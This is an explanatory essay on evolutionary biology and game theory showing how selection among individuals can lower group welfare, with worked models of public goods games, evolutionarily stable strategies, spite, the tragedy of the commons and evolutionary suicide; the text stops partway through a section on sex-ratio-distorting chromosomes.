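# Why selection on individuals does not guarantee the welfare of the group

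## What selection acts on, and what it would mean to optimise a group

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants leave more copies than others. Its best-known form is natural selection among organisms, but selection also acts on firms that grow or go bankrupt, habits that people pick up from one another, and instructions that programmers copy between programs. A variant spreads if it does better than the variants around it, whether or not its spread benefits the group as a whole. Selection can favour faster deer, which may make for a herd that loses few members to predators, but it can also favour more aggressive birds, which may make for a colony full of wounded birds.

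Biologists reached this position, and developed most of the vocabulary, through a long dispute over whether animals behave for the good of their species.

### Three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea, though he thinks it needs reworking and offers two new formulations. Lewontin noted that selection can also hold a population at a stable mixture of types, where the correlation in fitness between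 parent and offspring vanishes. His principles therefore describe when selection produces change, which it can act without doing.

The principles do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin explicitly allowed for cultural as well as genetic inheritance. They do not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still come to predominate. The principles also apply to molecules that are not alive. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed RNA with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, if supplies lasted, the descendants of one mutant molecule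 would outnumber those of one original molecule by about 40,000 to one after an hour. Without the interfering substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the substance was present.

Firms can meet the same conditions. Suppose bakery chains differ in how they set prices and train their staff. Each chain passes its routines on to new branches, and rivals may copy them. Profitable chains expand and unprofitable ones close. Heredity is the condition most likely to fail, because a shop that prospered when the council closed the road past its competitor has no successful routine to pass on.

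Written instructions can also meet the conditions for selection. A company might run several versions of the prompt that directs a language-model agent (a program that uses a text-generating AI model to carry out tasks), copy the versions that earn the most, with small edits, and delete the others. This is payoff-biased imitation, the copying of whatever earns more, which is also the usual model of how behaviour spreads among people. The population of prompts can change in a direction that nobody involved intends or even notices.

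In these cases, the thing that gets copied and the thing that succeeds or fails are not always the same. Philosophers of biology call the first a replicator and the second an interactor, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* traces to David Hull. An interactor meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and as a result some replicators leave more copies than others. An RNA molecule in a test tube is both. With deer, the genes are the replicators and the animal that does or doesn't outrun the bear is the interactor. With the company's agents, the text of the prompt gets copied and the running agent earns the money. Much of the argument about group selection is over whether a herd or a hive can also be an interactor, succeeding or failing as a whole in a way that affects which genes its members pass on.

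### Fitness and welfare

Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves. In a market or a simulation, fitness is the payoff that determines what gets copied. The definition uses the expected number because the actual number also depends on luck. For example, lightning may kill the fitter of two deer.

Group fitness is how much a group contributes to the next generation, measured here as the average fitness of its members. Biologists also use the term for the number of new groups a group produces, such as the daughter hives of a beehive. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* (Asher, 2025) distinguishes models that count new groups from models that count the offspring of a group's members. The two counts can diverge, since a hive may fill up with bees without ever founding another.

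Group welfare is how well the members do by some stated measure, such as food eaten, injuries avoided or total income. People have to choose that measure, and selection does not necessarily increase it.

A group's welfare can fall while its average fitness stays the same. Imagine an island with exactly 100 nest sites and a bird that lives for one year and breeds without mating. Each year 100 adults leave 100 surviving young, so average fitness is one. Then a variant appears that fights for nest sites. Suppose that when there are ten fighters and ninety peaceful birds, the fighters leave 18 surviving young in total and the peaceful birds leave 82. A fighter's fitness is then 1.8 and a peaceful bird's about 0.9, so fighters spread until they hold every site. Average fitness stays at one throughout because the number of sites fixes it. If welfare means freedom from injury, it falls as the fighters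 spread, but a count of the birds would not reveal the decline.

Lewontin drew attention to populations of this kind, in which some fixed resource such as space caps the total. Types keep displacing one another while mean fitness stays put. He thought that geneticists had widely confused relative fitness, which decides who displaces whom, with the absolute rate at which a population reproduces. Part of the confusion came from a famous result by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. In Lewontin's rendering, with *W* for mean fitness, it reads

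d*W*/d*t* = Var(*W*),

so the rate at which mean fitness changes equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance cannot be negative. Mean fitness, it would seem, can only rise or stand still, and selection looks like a process that steadily improves populations.

However, the theorem does not hold under frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's fitness depends on how common the variants around it are. The fighting birds are an example, and Lewontin thought such selection was common and perhaps the rule. Under it, absolute rates of reproduction may fall while selection continues to favour the relatively fitter type. He wrote that there was no information at all on how often selection among individuals changes a population's size or growth rate.

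### Herds of fleet deer

Groups often benefit from what their members do, but George C. Williams argued in his influential *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that little follows from this. *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (Sober and Wilson, 2011) sets out his distinction between an adaptation and a fortuitous benefit. It defines a trait as an adaptation for doing something if the trait evolved because selection favoured it for promoting that activity. Worms improve the soil, but their guts evolved because they feed worms, so the better soil is a by-product. Falling back into the water saves a flying fish's life, but gravity is enough to explain the fall, and selection never pitted flying fish against weightless ones.

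Williams's best-known case is a herd of deer that escapes from a bear. Each deer runs because its faster ancestors left more offspring than its slower ones. These separate escapes give the herd a low death rate, but it is still a herd of fleet deer rather than a fleet herd, meaning one that selection has shaped as a herd to escape bears. Williams imagined that in a fleet herd, deer with especially keen senses would stand guard and especially fast ones would lure the bear away from the rest. Such a herd might well lose fewer members than one in which every deer just runs, but selection among individuals gives no general reason to expect it. A decoy takes a risk for others, and unless it gains something in return or the others are its kin, deer that merely run will leave more young than decoys do.

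A group's success does not show that selection shaped the group to succeed, or how much better the group could do. Sober and Wilson, who disagree with Williams about much else, call his central rule Williams' Principle: adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. A group adaptation is then a trait that evolved because it helped groups compete with other groups. A benefit to the group that merely accumulates from individual adaptations does not count as one.

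For this rule, a group is a set of individuals who affect one another's fitness through the trait in question. Sober and Wilson imagine zebras that live in herds, some made up entirely of fast animals and others entirely of slow ones. The fast herds leave more offspring, and all the differences in fitness lie between herds. Sober and Wilson conclude that selection has still not acted on herds, because a zebra's chance of escape in this example depends only on its own speed. The same animals may form a group with respect to alarm calls but not with respect to speed.

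### From the good of the species to selection at several levels

Asher recounts that before the mid-1960s, explanations of animal social life often appealed to the good of the group. The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made this idea an explicit theory in his 1962 book *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*. He claimed that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained in a Web of Stories interview that, in this theory, animals give displays that reveal how crowded the population is and adjust their breeding accordingly. Sterelny, in *Return of the group*, adds the theory's evolutionary claim that populations without such controls tend to deplete their resources and go extinct.

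Maynard Smith opposed the theory but credited its author with recognising that this kind of restraint can evolve only if selection favours some groups over others, because any animal that breeds without restraint in a restrained population leaves more young. Lewontin compared the situation to a run on a bank. If the bank is short of funds, each depositor does best to withdraw at once, whatever the others do, but if they all do so, the bank fails and everyone loses. Similarly, cooperation is not stable under selection within a group if any single member can gain by abandoning it.

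The ornithologist David Lack replied that restraint may not be a sacrifice. Suppose that a pair of birds that lays eight eggs can find enough food to raise only three chicks, while a pair that lays five can raise four. Selection on individuals then favours laying five. Birds that lay fewer eggs than they could may simply be leaving the most surviving young, though an observer may think they are holding back for the good of the group. A population can also stay steady without restraint. According to the biographical entry *Lack, David Lambert*, his research, published in 1954, supported the view that numbers are limited mainly by forces such as hunger and predation, which have a stronger effect as a population becomes denser.

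Williams's critique was broader, and Lewontin, who thought it the best available, divided it into three arguments. First, ordinary individual selection can explain many supposed sacrifices. Ageing, which might seem to spare food for the young, can result from selection for higher fertility earlier in life. Second, other behaviour, such as alarm calls and maternal care, can evolve because the animals that benefit are relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. Third, Williams argued that the self-regulation Wynne-Edwards set out to explain does not occur. Populations do crash, and sometimes die out. Showing that a population keeps itself at the best size requires knowing what that size is, and the only evidence was ecologists' impression that the animals were not overcrowded. Lewontin called this argument for self-regulation circular.

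Lewontin added that selection among populations is slower than selection within them. Populations usually last for many individual lifetimes, so they form and die out less often than individuals are born and die, while selection within each population acts in the opposite direction every generation. A single selfish mutant or immigrant is enough to start the decline. He expected selection among populations to matter mainly where colonies are small and short-lived and a few founders start each new one.

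Neither man thought group selection impossible. House mice carry a gene variant known as *t*, which a male with one copy passes to about 85 per cent of his effective sperm instead of the usual half. A male with two copies is sterile. Mice live in small groups dominated by one or two males, so occasionally a group has only sterile males and dies out, along with its copies of *t*. Sober and Wilson report that Williams accepted this in 1966 as the only well-documented case of group selection in nature. Lewontin added the example of the myxoma virus, which killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits when it first reached Australia and grew milder over the following years. Mosquitoes spread the virus, and they do not bite dead rabbits. Mildness gave a virus no advantage inside the rabbit, but if the viruses in each rabbit are treated as a group, the deadliest groups died with their hosts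 before they could spread.

Group selection was out of favour for much of the rest of the century. The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober did much to revive it in the 1990s, but in a different form. Williams had attacked the claim that animal groups are generally adapted for their own survival. Wilson and Sober defended multilevel selection theory, which holds that selection can act at several levels at once, among the members of a group and among groups, and that the result depends on which is stronger.

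Sober and Wilson's standard case is a population divided into groups with different proportions of altruists, individuals who raise the fitness of others while lowering their own. Within every group the altruists do worse than their selfish neighbours, but groups with many altruists do better than groups with few. Selection within groups and selection between groups therefore act in opposite directions, and either may be stronger. If selfishness eliminates altruism, group selection has still taken place but has produced no group adaptation. Group selection is thus necessary but not sufficient for group adaptation, and the new theory does not justify assuming that a given group is well designed. D. S. Wilson insists on this himself in ProSocial World's *Williams rule and its relevance for positive change efforts*, where he argues that traits that give an individual an advantage over others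 in its group are often bad for the group.

The revival of group selection has not ended the dispute. Asher describes less resistance to the idea but continued debate about how to interpret it, and he quotes Maynard Smith's complaint that the argument is about "what words we should use to explain our model". If group selection only means that an individual's fitness depends on the other members of its group, a critic can call the process frequency-dependent selection on individuals and predict the same results. This is a reasonable objection to the revivalists' terminology, but it does not support Wynne-Edwards's central claim that animal populations generally evolve to look after themselves, which both Williams and the revivalists reject.

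## How a trait can spread while everyone's payoff falls

A trait spreads when its bearers have a higher payoff than the population average, even if that average is falling. If the trait harms others more than it benefits its bearers, the average falls as the trait spreads. Eventually even the bearers may have a lower payoff than anyone did before the trait appeared. A small mathematical model shows how this happens.

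### The replicator equation

The standard equation for this kind of selection is the replicator equation. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the population that has variant *i*, *w*ᵢ the fitness of that variant and *W* the average fitness. Then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *W*).

In the replicator equation, variants that do better than average make up a growing share of the population, and those that do worse make up a shrinking one. The equation assumes a population so large that chance plays no part. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, date the equation to 1978 and its name to 1983, though versions had already appeared in population genetics and in work on chemical networks.

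*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that the equation describes both individuals who reproduce at a rate proportional to their fitness and individuals who copy better-performing behaviour with a probability proportional to the gain they expect. The equation can therefore describe bacteria, people, or language-model agents whose operators copy the settings of the highest earners.

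### A shared pot

In a public goods game, players choose whether to contribute to a common pot. In this example, members of a very large population meet in random groups of four, and each player starts with one unit. Contributors put their unit into the pot, and free-riders keep theirs. The pot then doubles, and the four players split it equally. Each player receives half a unit for every contributor in the group, and free-riders also have the unit they kept.

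In a group of four, each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. But each contributed unit is doubled and then split four ways, so the contributor gets back only half a unit. Contributing therefore lowers a player's payoff by 0.5, whatever the others do. With *n* players and a multiplier of *k*, contributing one unit changes the contributor's payoff by *k*/*n* − 1, which here is 2/4 − 1 = −0.5.

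Now let *x* be the share of contributors in the whole population. A player's three partners include 3*x* contributors on average, who bring the player 1.5*x*. Contributors also get back 0.5 from their own unit, while free-riders keep 1. Contributors therefore earn 0.5 + 1.5*x*, free-riders earn 1 + 1.5*x*, and the average payoff is 1 + *x*. If payoff determines what people copy, the replicator equation becomes

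d*x*/d*t* = −0.5*x*(1 − *x*).

| Share of contributors | Contributor's payoff | Free-rider's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 2.35 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.1 |

The share of contributors falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after about 4.4 units of time and to 0.1 after another 4.4. The average payoff falls from 1.9 towards 1. By the end free-riders earn about 1 each, much less than the 1.85 that contributors earned at the start, yet no player could have earned more by contributing at any point.

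The result depends on the multiplier. *First carrot, then stick* analyses the same kind of game and finds that free-riders take over when the multiplier is smaller than the group size, and contributors take over when it is larger. The result also depends on random grouping. If contributors mostly met other contributors, they would receive more from their partners than free-riders would.

The term 1.5*x* appears in both payoffs, so it does not affect the difference between them. Hofbauer and Sigmund state more generally that adding the same amount to every variant's payoff against a given opponent leaves the replicator equation unchanged. Suppose contributors also cleaned the air, which raised everyone's payoff by a further 10*x*. Contributors would disappear at the same speed, but the average payoff would fall from 10.9 to 1. The speed and direction of selection therefore do not indicate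 how much the population is losing.

*The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* describes a similar case in phage φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Two strains competed inside the same host cells. One came from conditions where many viruses infect each cell, and the other from conditions where few do. The first strain acted as the free-rider. It was fitter than the resident strain when it was rare, but average fitness was lower once it had taken over.

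### What Fisher's theorem leaves out

Average fitness can change because the shares of the variants change or because the fitness of each variant changes. Since *W* = Σ*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, the rules of calculus give

d*W*/d*t* = Σ*w*ᵢ(d*x*ᵢ/d*t*) + Σ*x*ᵢ(d*w*ᵢ/d*t*).

Replacing d*x*ᵢ/d*t* in the first sum with the right-hand side of the replicator equation gives Σ*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ² − *W*², which is the variance in fitness. So

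d*W*/d*t* = variance in fitness + average change in each variant's own fitness.

Svensson and Connallon (2018) derive this rule for two variants in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*. The variance is never negative, but the average change in the variants' own fitness can be negative and can outweigh the variance. Svensson and Connallon credit the geneticist Sewall Wright with first noticing that selection can lower a population's average fitness.

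In the shared-pot game, suppose the share of contributors drops from 0.9 to 0.8. If contributors still earned 1.85 and free-riders still earned 2.35, the average would rise from 1.9 to 1.95, because more people would be free-riding, which pays better. But everyone meets fewer contributors, so both payoffs drop by 0.15 and the average falls to 1.8. In the exact rule, the variance is 0.25*x*(1 − *x*) and the average change in the variants' own payoffs is −0.75*x*(1 − *x*), so at every mixture of the two types, the worsening social environment lowers the average payoff by three times as much as selection directly raises it.

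This rule helps explain Fisher's theorem, which does not hold under frequency-dependent selection if it describes the total change in mean fitness. Price (1972) argued in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* that Fisher had never meant the total change. On Price's reading, the part of the change due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variance from the separate effects of genes rather than from how they combine. In the shared-pot game, players copy each variant whole, so all of the variance counts.

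Fisher assigned every other influence on mean fitness to the environment, including climate, crowding, other species and even the frequencies of genes in the population itself. In this sense, a bird that lives among more fighters than its parents did has a worse environment, even if nothing else on the island has changed. Price inferred that Fisher took little interest in the total change in mean fitness because he knew it must usually be close to zero. A species would overrun the earth if its births far exceeded its deaths for long, and would die out if its deaths far exceeded its births. On the island with 100 nest sites, the loss that fighters inflict on other birds exactly offsets selection's direct effect.

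On this reading the theorem is correct, and Price thought it held as generally as Fisher had claimed, but it does not guarantee that average fitness rises. At each moment selection makes a population better suited to the conditions of an instant earlier, but those conditions keep changing, partly because of selection. Price concluded that mean fitness "is about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". He therefore found the theorem disappointing and wanted one about fitness measured against a fixed standard.

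Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, values the theorem more highly than Price does because it isolates selection's own contribution. In one of his examples, selfish individuals do best, so selfishness spreads even as it lowers the population's average fitness. Comparing individuals correctly predicts this, whereas comparing the average fitness of populations would wrongly suggest that selflessness should spread. Gardner adds that population geneticists who found falling averages in their models had refuted the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species, not the idea that individuals evolve as if to maximise their own fitness. He also discusses an exception to the second idea, which is that individuals who interact with relatives may evolve to sacrifice some of their own fitness. He and Price agree on the mathematics, and neither thinks it guarantees the welfare of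 a population.

### When average fitness does rise

If each variant's fitness is constant, the variance is the only term left in the rule, and average fitness rises until one variant has replaced the rest. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, show this for the simplest form of the replicator equation. The RNA molecules in Spiegelman's test tubes come close to this case until supplies run short. A molecule that copies itself twice as fast does so whatever its neighbours are, and the average rate of copying rises as it takes over.

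Bratus and colleagues also describe partnership games, which are games of common interest in which the two players in an encounter always receive the same payoff. A variant that does well in such a game gives its partners exactly as much as it gets, so its spread improves conditions for everyone else. The average change in the variants' own fitness then equals the variance in fitness, so average fitness rises at twice the rate that the variance alone would produce.

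The average payoff can rise and still end well below the best possible outcome. Suppose people meet in random pairs and use one of two messaging apps. Two users of the better app earn 2 each, two users of the worse app earn 1 each, and people with different apps can't talk and earn nothing. The better app spreads only if more than a third of people already use it. If a fifth do, the worse app takes over. The average payoff then rises from 0.72 to 1, although everyone would earn 2 if they all switched to the better app together.

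Selection also helps in other cases. In the shared-pot game with a multiplier of 5, contributors gain by contributing, and the average payoff rises as they spread, although players in the same group can still earn different amounts. Svensson and Connallon describe a case where two variants compete mainly with their own kind. Each has an advantage when it is rare, so both persist. If they live on completely different resources but are otherwise alike, the population eventually grows to twice the size either could reach alone. Depending on how each variant affects the others, frequency-dependent selection can thus raise or lower how well a population does, and under some conditions it can drive a population extinct.

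### Stable states that nobody would choose

Maynard Smith helped develop the main tool for finding the stable outcomes of this kind of selection. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) define an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, as one that, if all members of a population adopt it, no mutant strategy can outperform.

Hofbauer and Sigmund express the definition as two conditions. Write *E*(*a*, *b*) for the payoff to a player who uses strategy *a* against an opponent who uses *b*. A strategy *s* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *m*,

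- *E*(*m*, *s*) ≤ *E*(*s*, *s*), and
- if these two are equal, *E*(*m*, *m*) < *E*(*s*, *m*).

So a rare mutant must not do better against residents than they do against each other. If it does equally well against residents, it must do worse against mutants than residents do. Neither condition compares *E*(*s*, *s*) with *E*(*m*, *m*), the comparison that would show whether a population of residents is better off than a population of mutants.

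In the shared-pot game with a multiplier of 2, withholding is an ESS because a lone contributor earns 0.5 while the free-riders earn 1. Contributing is not an ESS, because a lone free-rider earns 2.5 while the contributors earn about 2. The only stable state, in which everyone withholds, has the lowest average payoff.

Stable mixtures can be wasteful too. Svensson and Connallon describe a case in which one variant's fitness falls as it becomes more common, while another's stays constant. Suppose shorebirds feed either on a rich beach or on poorer ground inland. Inland birds always have a fitness of 1.5, and beach birds have a fitness of 2 − *p*, where *p* is the share of birds that use the beach. Selection favours beach birds until half the population feeds there, when both kinds have a fitness of 1.5. Average fitness would be highest, at about 1.56, if only a quarter of the birds used the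 beach. Selection carries the population past this point, until its average fitness is the same as it would have been without the beach.

### Getting ahead by holding others back

In all of these cases, copying depends on relative payoff. The difference between earning more and earning more than others matters little in a very large population, because one player's choice barely affects competitors. In a small population, this difference can reverse the outcome.

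If the four players sharing the pot are the whole population and the multiplier is 5, each contributed unit returns 5/4 to the player who gave it, so contributing raises that player's own payoff by 0.25. When three players contribute and one does not, the contributors earn 3.75 each and the free-rider earns 4.75. The free-rider could earn 5 by contributing, but would then only match the others. All four draw the same amount from the pot, so a free-rider always has 1 more than a contributor, whatever the multiplier. If players copy the higher earner, withholding spreads, and everyone's payoff falls from 5 when all contribute to 1 when none do.

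Between these extremes, suppose that groups of *n* form at random in a population of *N*. On average, a contributor then earns more than a free-rider by

(*k*/*n*) × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) − 1.

Population size matters because players cannot be their own partners, so a contributor has one fewer contributor to meet than a free-rider does. The expression is close to *k*/*n* − 1 when *N* is huge, as before, and equals −1 when the group is the whole population. With groups of four and a multiplier of 5, contributing spreads only if the population has more than 16 members.

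Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adapted the definition of an ESS to finite populations and found that, in general, a player who follows such a strategy acts to lower competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. He called this behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it becomes stronger as the population gets smaller.

In biology, spite usually means harming oneself to harm someone else. W. D. Hamilton suggested in 1970 how selection might favour it, and Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) reconstruct his argument in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. Relatedness measures how much more alike individuals are than random members of the population. If the population includes the individual doing the harm, everyone else is slightly less like that individual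 than a random member is, because the random member could be that same individual. Relatedness to the others is then −1/(*N* − 1), which is negligible in a population of a million but −0.25 in a population of five. Harming others who are negatively related can help copies of one's own genes to spread.

Patel and colleagues accept that small populations favour harmful behaviour but deny that indiscriminate harm is spite. If the number of places in the next generation is fixed, harming some individuals frees places for others, including the offspring of the one that did the harm. Once this benefit is counted, the harm is selfish. They argue that true spite requires an animal to target individuals less closely related to it than its other competitors are.

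Their main example is territory. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a letter in *Nature*, discusses the idea that animals may keep others away from resources by holding larger territories than they need. Patel and colleagues worked through a version of the model in which holding more land reduces the number of offspring an animal has. Selection settles on a territory of size 1/(*aN*), where *a* measures the reduction for each extra unit of territory and *N* is the population size, so halving the population doubles the territory. Earlier work had predicted the same size and called the behaviour spite. The dispute is therefore over how to classify the behaviour, not over what animals will do. The free-rider in the population of four is spiteful if judged by payoff, since it gives up 0.25 to deprive each of the others of 1.25, but selfish if judged by the number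 of copies it leaves.

Whether a population is small also depends on who competes with whom. Patel and colleagues give the example of male fig wasps that compete for females inside a single fig. A forest may contain millions of wasps, but each male's rivals are the few other males in the same fig.

Selection on relative payoff can also make contests more wasteful. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* studies players who pay to enter a contest and then spend effort to win a prize. In a finite population, players who follow an evolutionarily stable strategy enter more often and spend more than players who maximise their own payoff, and their total spending can exceed the value of the prize.

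### The height of forest trees

Contests can waste resources in large populations too. Trees compete for light, but a hectare of forest receives about the same amount whether its leaves are five metres above the ground or forty. To build and maintain a trunk and lift water up it, a tall tree uses energy that could have gone into seeds. But a tree much shorter than its neighbours gets less light because they shade it.

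Suppose that two neighbouring trees share 10 units of light. If they are equally tall, each gets 5. If one is taller, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Growing tall uses 2 units. Two short trees are left with 5 each. If one of them grows tall, it is left with 6 and its neighbour with 2, so tallness spreads. When both are tall, each is left with 3, and neither would gain by being short, because a short tree beside a tall one gets only 2. Tallness is therefore an ESS, even though it leaves the trees with two-fifths less for growth and seeds than if all were short. Overtopping a neighbour gains a tree 3 units of light, so tallness would not spread if the extra height used more than 3. As trees get taller, the light needed for extra height can rise enough to stop selection for still taller trees, though this may happen at a height far above what would be best for the trees as a group.

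Real trees also benefit from height in other ways. Wind carries seeds further from a tall tree, and deer cannot reach high leaves, so some of the trunk would be worth growing even without rivals. The wasted height is the part that only keeps a tree out of its neighbours' shade. If every tree were shorter by that amount, they would all catch as much light as before and have more energy left for seeds. But the first mutant to grow taller would shade the others and leave more offspring.

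## Selection that exhausts resources or drives a population extinct

Some resources shrink when individuals compete for them, unlike the sunlight that trees compete for. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin illustrated this problem, which he called the tragedy of the commons, with herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds a cow gets all of its milk, but all the herders share the loss of grass. Each herder therefore gains by adding another cow even when there are already too many, and the cattle eventually destroy the pasture.

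Selection can produce the same result without anyone weighing gains against losses. Suppose a species of beetle eats the leaves of grown plants, and a mutant also eats seedlings. The mutant immediately gets more food and leaves more young than other beetles. A few years later there are fewer plants, but the shortage affects all the beetles, so the seedling-eaters keep their advantage and continue to spread.

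Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, apply Hardin's term to any case in which competition over a resource reduces the resource and lowers the average fitness of the group. They distinguish three types of resource:

- Some resources exist before anyone competes for them, like the pasture. For viruses that infect bacteria, the resource is the bacteria, and viruses that are too virulent destroy the hosts they live on.
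- Individuals create other resources by cooperating. Yeast cells make an enzyme, invertase, that helps the whole group to break down sucrose, so a cell can benefit from the enzyme without making any. This is the situation in the public goods game.
- Individuals create a third type by holding back from conflict. A forest of short trees is one example. Another is an environment free of bacteriocins, which are toxins that bacteria release against members of their own species. Releasing the toxin kills the cell that does it but benefits immune members of the same clone, who lose their competitors.

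One behaviour can involve more than one type. Bacteria that release toxins called bacteriocins destroy a toxin-free environment, but immune bacteria can also free-ride by leaving others to make the toxin.

Competition does not always cause a tragedy. If one plant takes all the light from its neighbour but produces as many seeds as the two would have produced together, the group's seed production does not fall.

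Rankin and colleagues also separate tragedies by how much damage they do. In a component tragedy, selfish behaviour lowers the group's fitness but the group survives. In *Melipona* bees, for example, more larvae become queens than would be best for the colony, but enough become workers to keep it going. In a collapsing tragedy, the resource disappears, and the group may disappear with it. In the Cape honey bee, for example, some workers stop helping and lay their own eggs, leaving too few working bees to sustain the colony, which collapses.

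### A model of evolutionary suicide

When selection makes a viable population unable to persist, biologists call the process evolutionary suicide. *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (Vitale and Kisdi, 2018) traces the earliest example to a 1994 model by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams, in which a prey species' foraging effort evolves until the species dies out. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) later showed when this happens, and that it can happen even in simple models where individuals differ only in the evolving trait.

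Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give a model that is close to Hardin's pasture. Let *N* be the density of a resource, such as a plant, and *C* the density of the consumers that eat it. The consumers harvest with intensity *s*. Then

d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*aN*/(1 + *N*) − *d* − *bN*] − *sNC*

d*C*/d*t* = *esNC* − (*m* + *cC*)*C*.

In the first equation, *aN*/(1 + *N*) is the plant's birth rate, *d* + *bN* is its death rate, and *sNC* is what the consumers eat. The birth rate falls towards zero as the plant becomes rare, perhaps because pollinators no longer find it. Ecologists call this disadvantage of rarity an Allee effect. In the second equation, *e* measures how efficiently consumers turn food into offspring, *m* is their basic death rate, and *cC* is the additional death rate from competition among them.

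With *a* = 2.25, *b* = *c* = *e* = 1, *d* = 0.125 and *m* = 0.05, the plant settles at a density of 1 when there are no consumers. It dies out if its density falls below 0.125.

Now suppose that all the consumers harvest with intensity 0.5. These are the residents. The plant settles at a density of about 0.58 and the consumers at about 0.24. A few mutants appear that harvest with intensity *s*′. Their invasion fitness is the long-term growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment that the residents have created. Here it is

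*es*′*N* − *m* − *cC*.

The residents' numbers are steady, so their growth rate is zero and *esN* = *m* + *cC*. Substituting this gives an invasion fitness of *e*(*s*′ − *s*)*N*. For a mutant with an intensity of 0.51, this is 0.01 × 0.58, or about 0.006. Because this is positive, the mutants increase and replace the residents.

The selection gradient is the rate at which invasion fitness changes as the mutant's trait changes. In this model it equals *eN*, which is positive as long as any of the plant remains. Selection therefore always favours more intensive harvesting, with the following results:

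| Harvesting intensity | Plant density | Consumer density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.66 | 0 | 0 |

As harvesting intensity rises, the consumers first become more numerous and then decline, but at an intensity of 0.65 their numbers are still about 60 per cent of their peak. Above about 0.657, no steady state with both species exists. The consumers eat the plant faster than it can regrow, its density falls below 0.125, and both species die out. Harvesting less would have kept the population alive, but even during the collapse the most intensive harvesters decline more slowly than the others, so they make up a growing share of the survivors.

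### Why the fall must be sudden

The jump from 0.14 to zero is essential. Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2000) proved in *Evolutionary Suicide and Evolution of Dispersal in Structured Metapopulations* that evolutionary suicide in their model requires population size to drop abruptly to zero as the trait changes. If population size instead declines smoothly to zero, selection pushes the trait away from the point of extinction.

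When a population's trait is near the value at which its size falls smoothly to zero, the residents are so rare that they hardly affect their environment. A mutant therefore lives in almost the same conditions as it would alone. If its trait lies beyond the point of extinction, it cannot sustain itself in those conditions, so its invasion fitness is negative and it disappears. Viable mutants whose traits lie further from that point do better than the residents and replace them.

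The consumers in the model above also face a smooth boundary of this kind, at low harvesting intensity. A consumer that harvests with an intensity of 0.05 or less cannot get enough food to replace itself, even when the plant is at its full density of 1. As intensity falls towards 0.05, the number of consumers falls gradually to zero. But selection never takes the population there, because a mutant that harvests less than the residents always has a negative invasion fitness.

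At an abrupt drop, by contrast, the residents are still common and strongly affect their environment. A mutant can do well in the conditions they maintain even though a population made up entirely of such mutants would destroy those conditions. In a magazine article on the theory, Mats Gyllenberg describes this as a graph of population size against the evolving trait. The curve for the surviving population ends well above zero, and selection moves the population along the curve to that endpoint, where it goes extinct. He adds that when a species dies out by gradually becoming rarer, the cause must be something else.

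An abrupt drop is necessary but not sufficient, because selection may hold the trait at a safe value or move it away from the drop. Gyllenberg and colleagues studied animals that live in many separate patches of habitat and may die while moving between them. Occasional catastrophes wipe out the animals in a patch, and migrants then recolonise it. Selection on the tendency to leave a patch can drive the whole network of populations extinct, but only under certain conditions, such as when catastrophes strike all patches at the same rate and there is an Allee effect within patches.

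Parvinen and Dieckmann also showed that evolutionary suicide can occur even when selection consistently maximises some measure of fitness, which earlier models had seemed to rule out. When they removed direct competition among consumers by setting *c* to zero, selection still favoured ever more intensive harvesting, but now the two species began to rise and fall in cycles, which grew until both died out. In another example, each variant's advantage over the others stayed the same whatever the make-up of the population, and selection still led to extinction. This is possible because two growth rates can both fall below zero while the difference between them stays constant.

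### A chromosome that produces only sons

Selection can also favour a gene that harms the population if the gene gets into more than the usual half of a carrier's offspring, as the *t* variant does in house mice. In mammals and fruit flies, a father normally passes his Y chromosome to about half of his offspring, which become sons, and his X chromosome to the rest, which become daughters. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton considered an extreme case, in which a male passes a mutant Y chromosome to all of his offspring and so has only sons.

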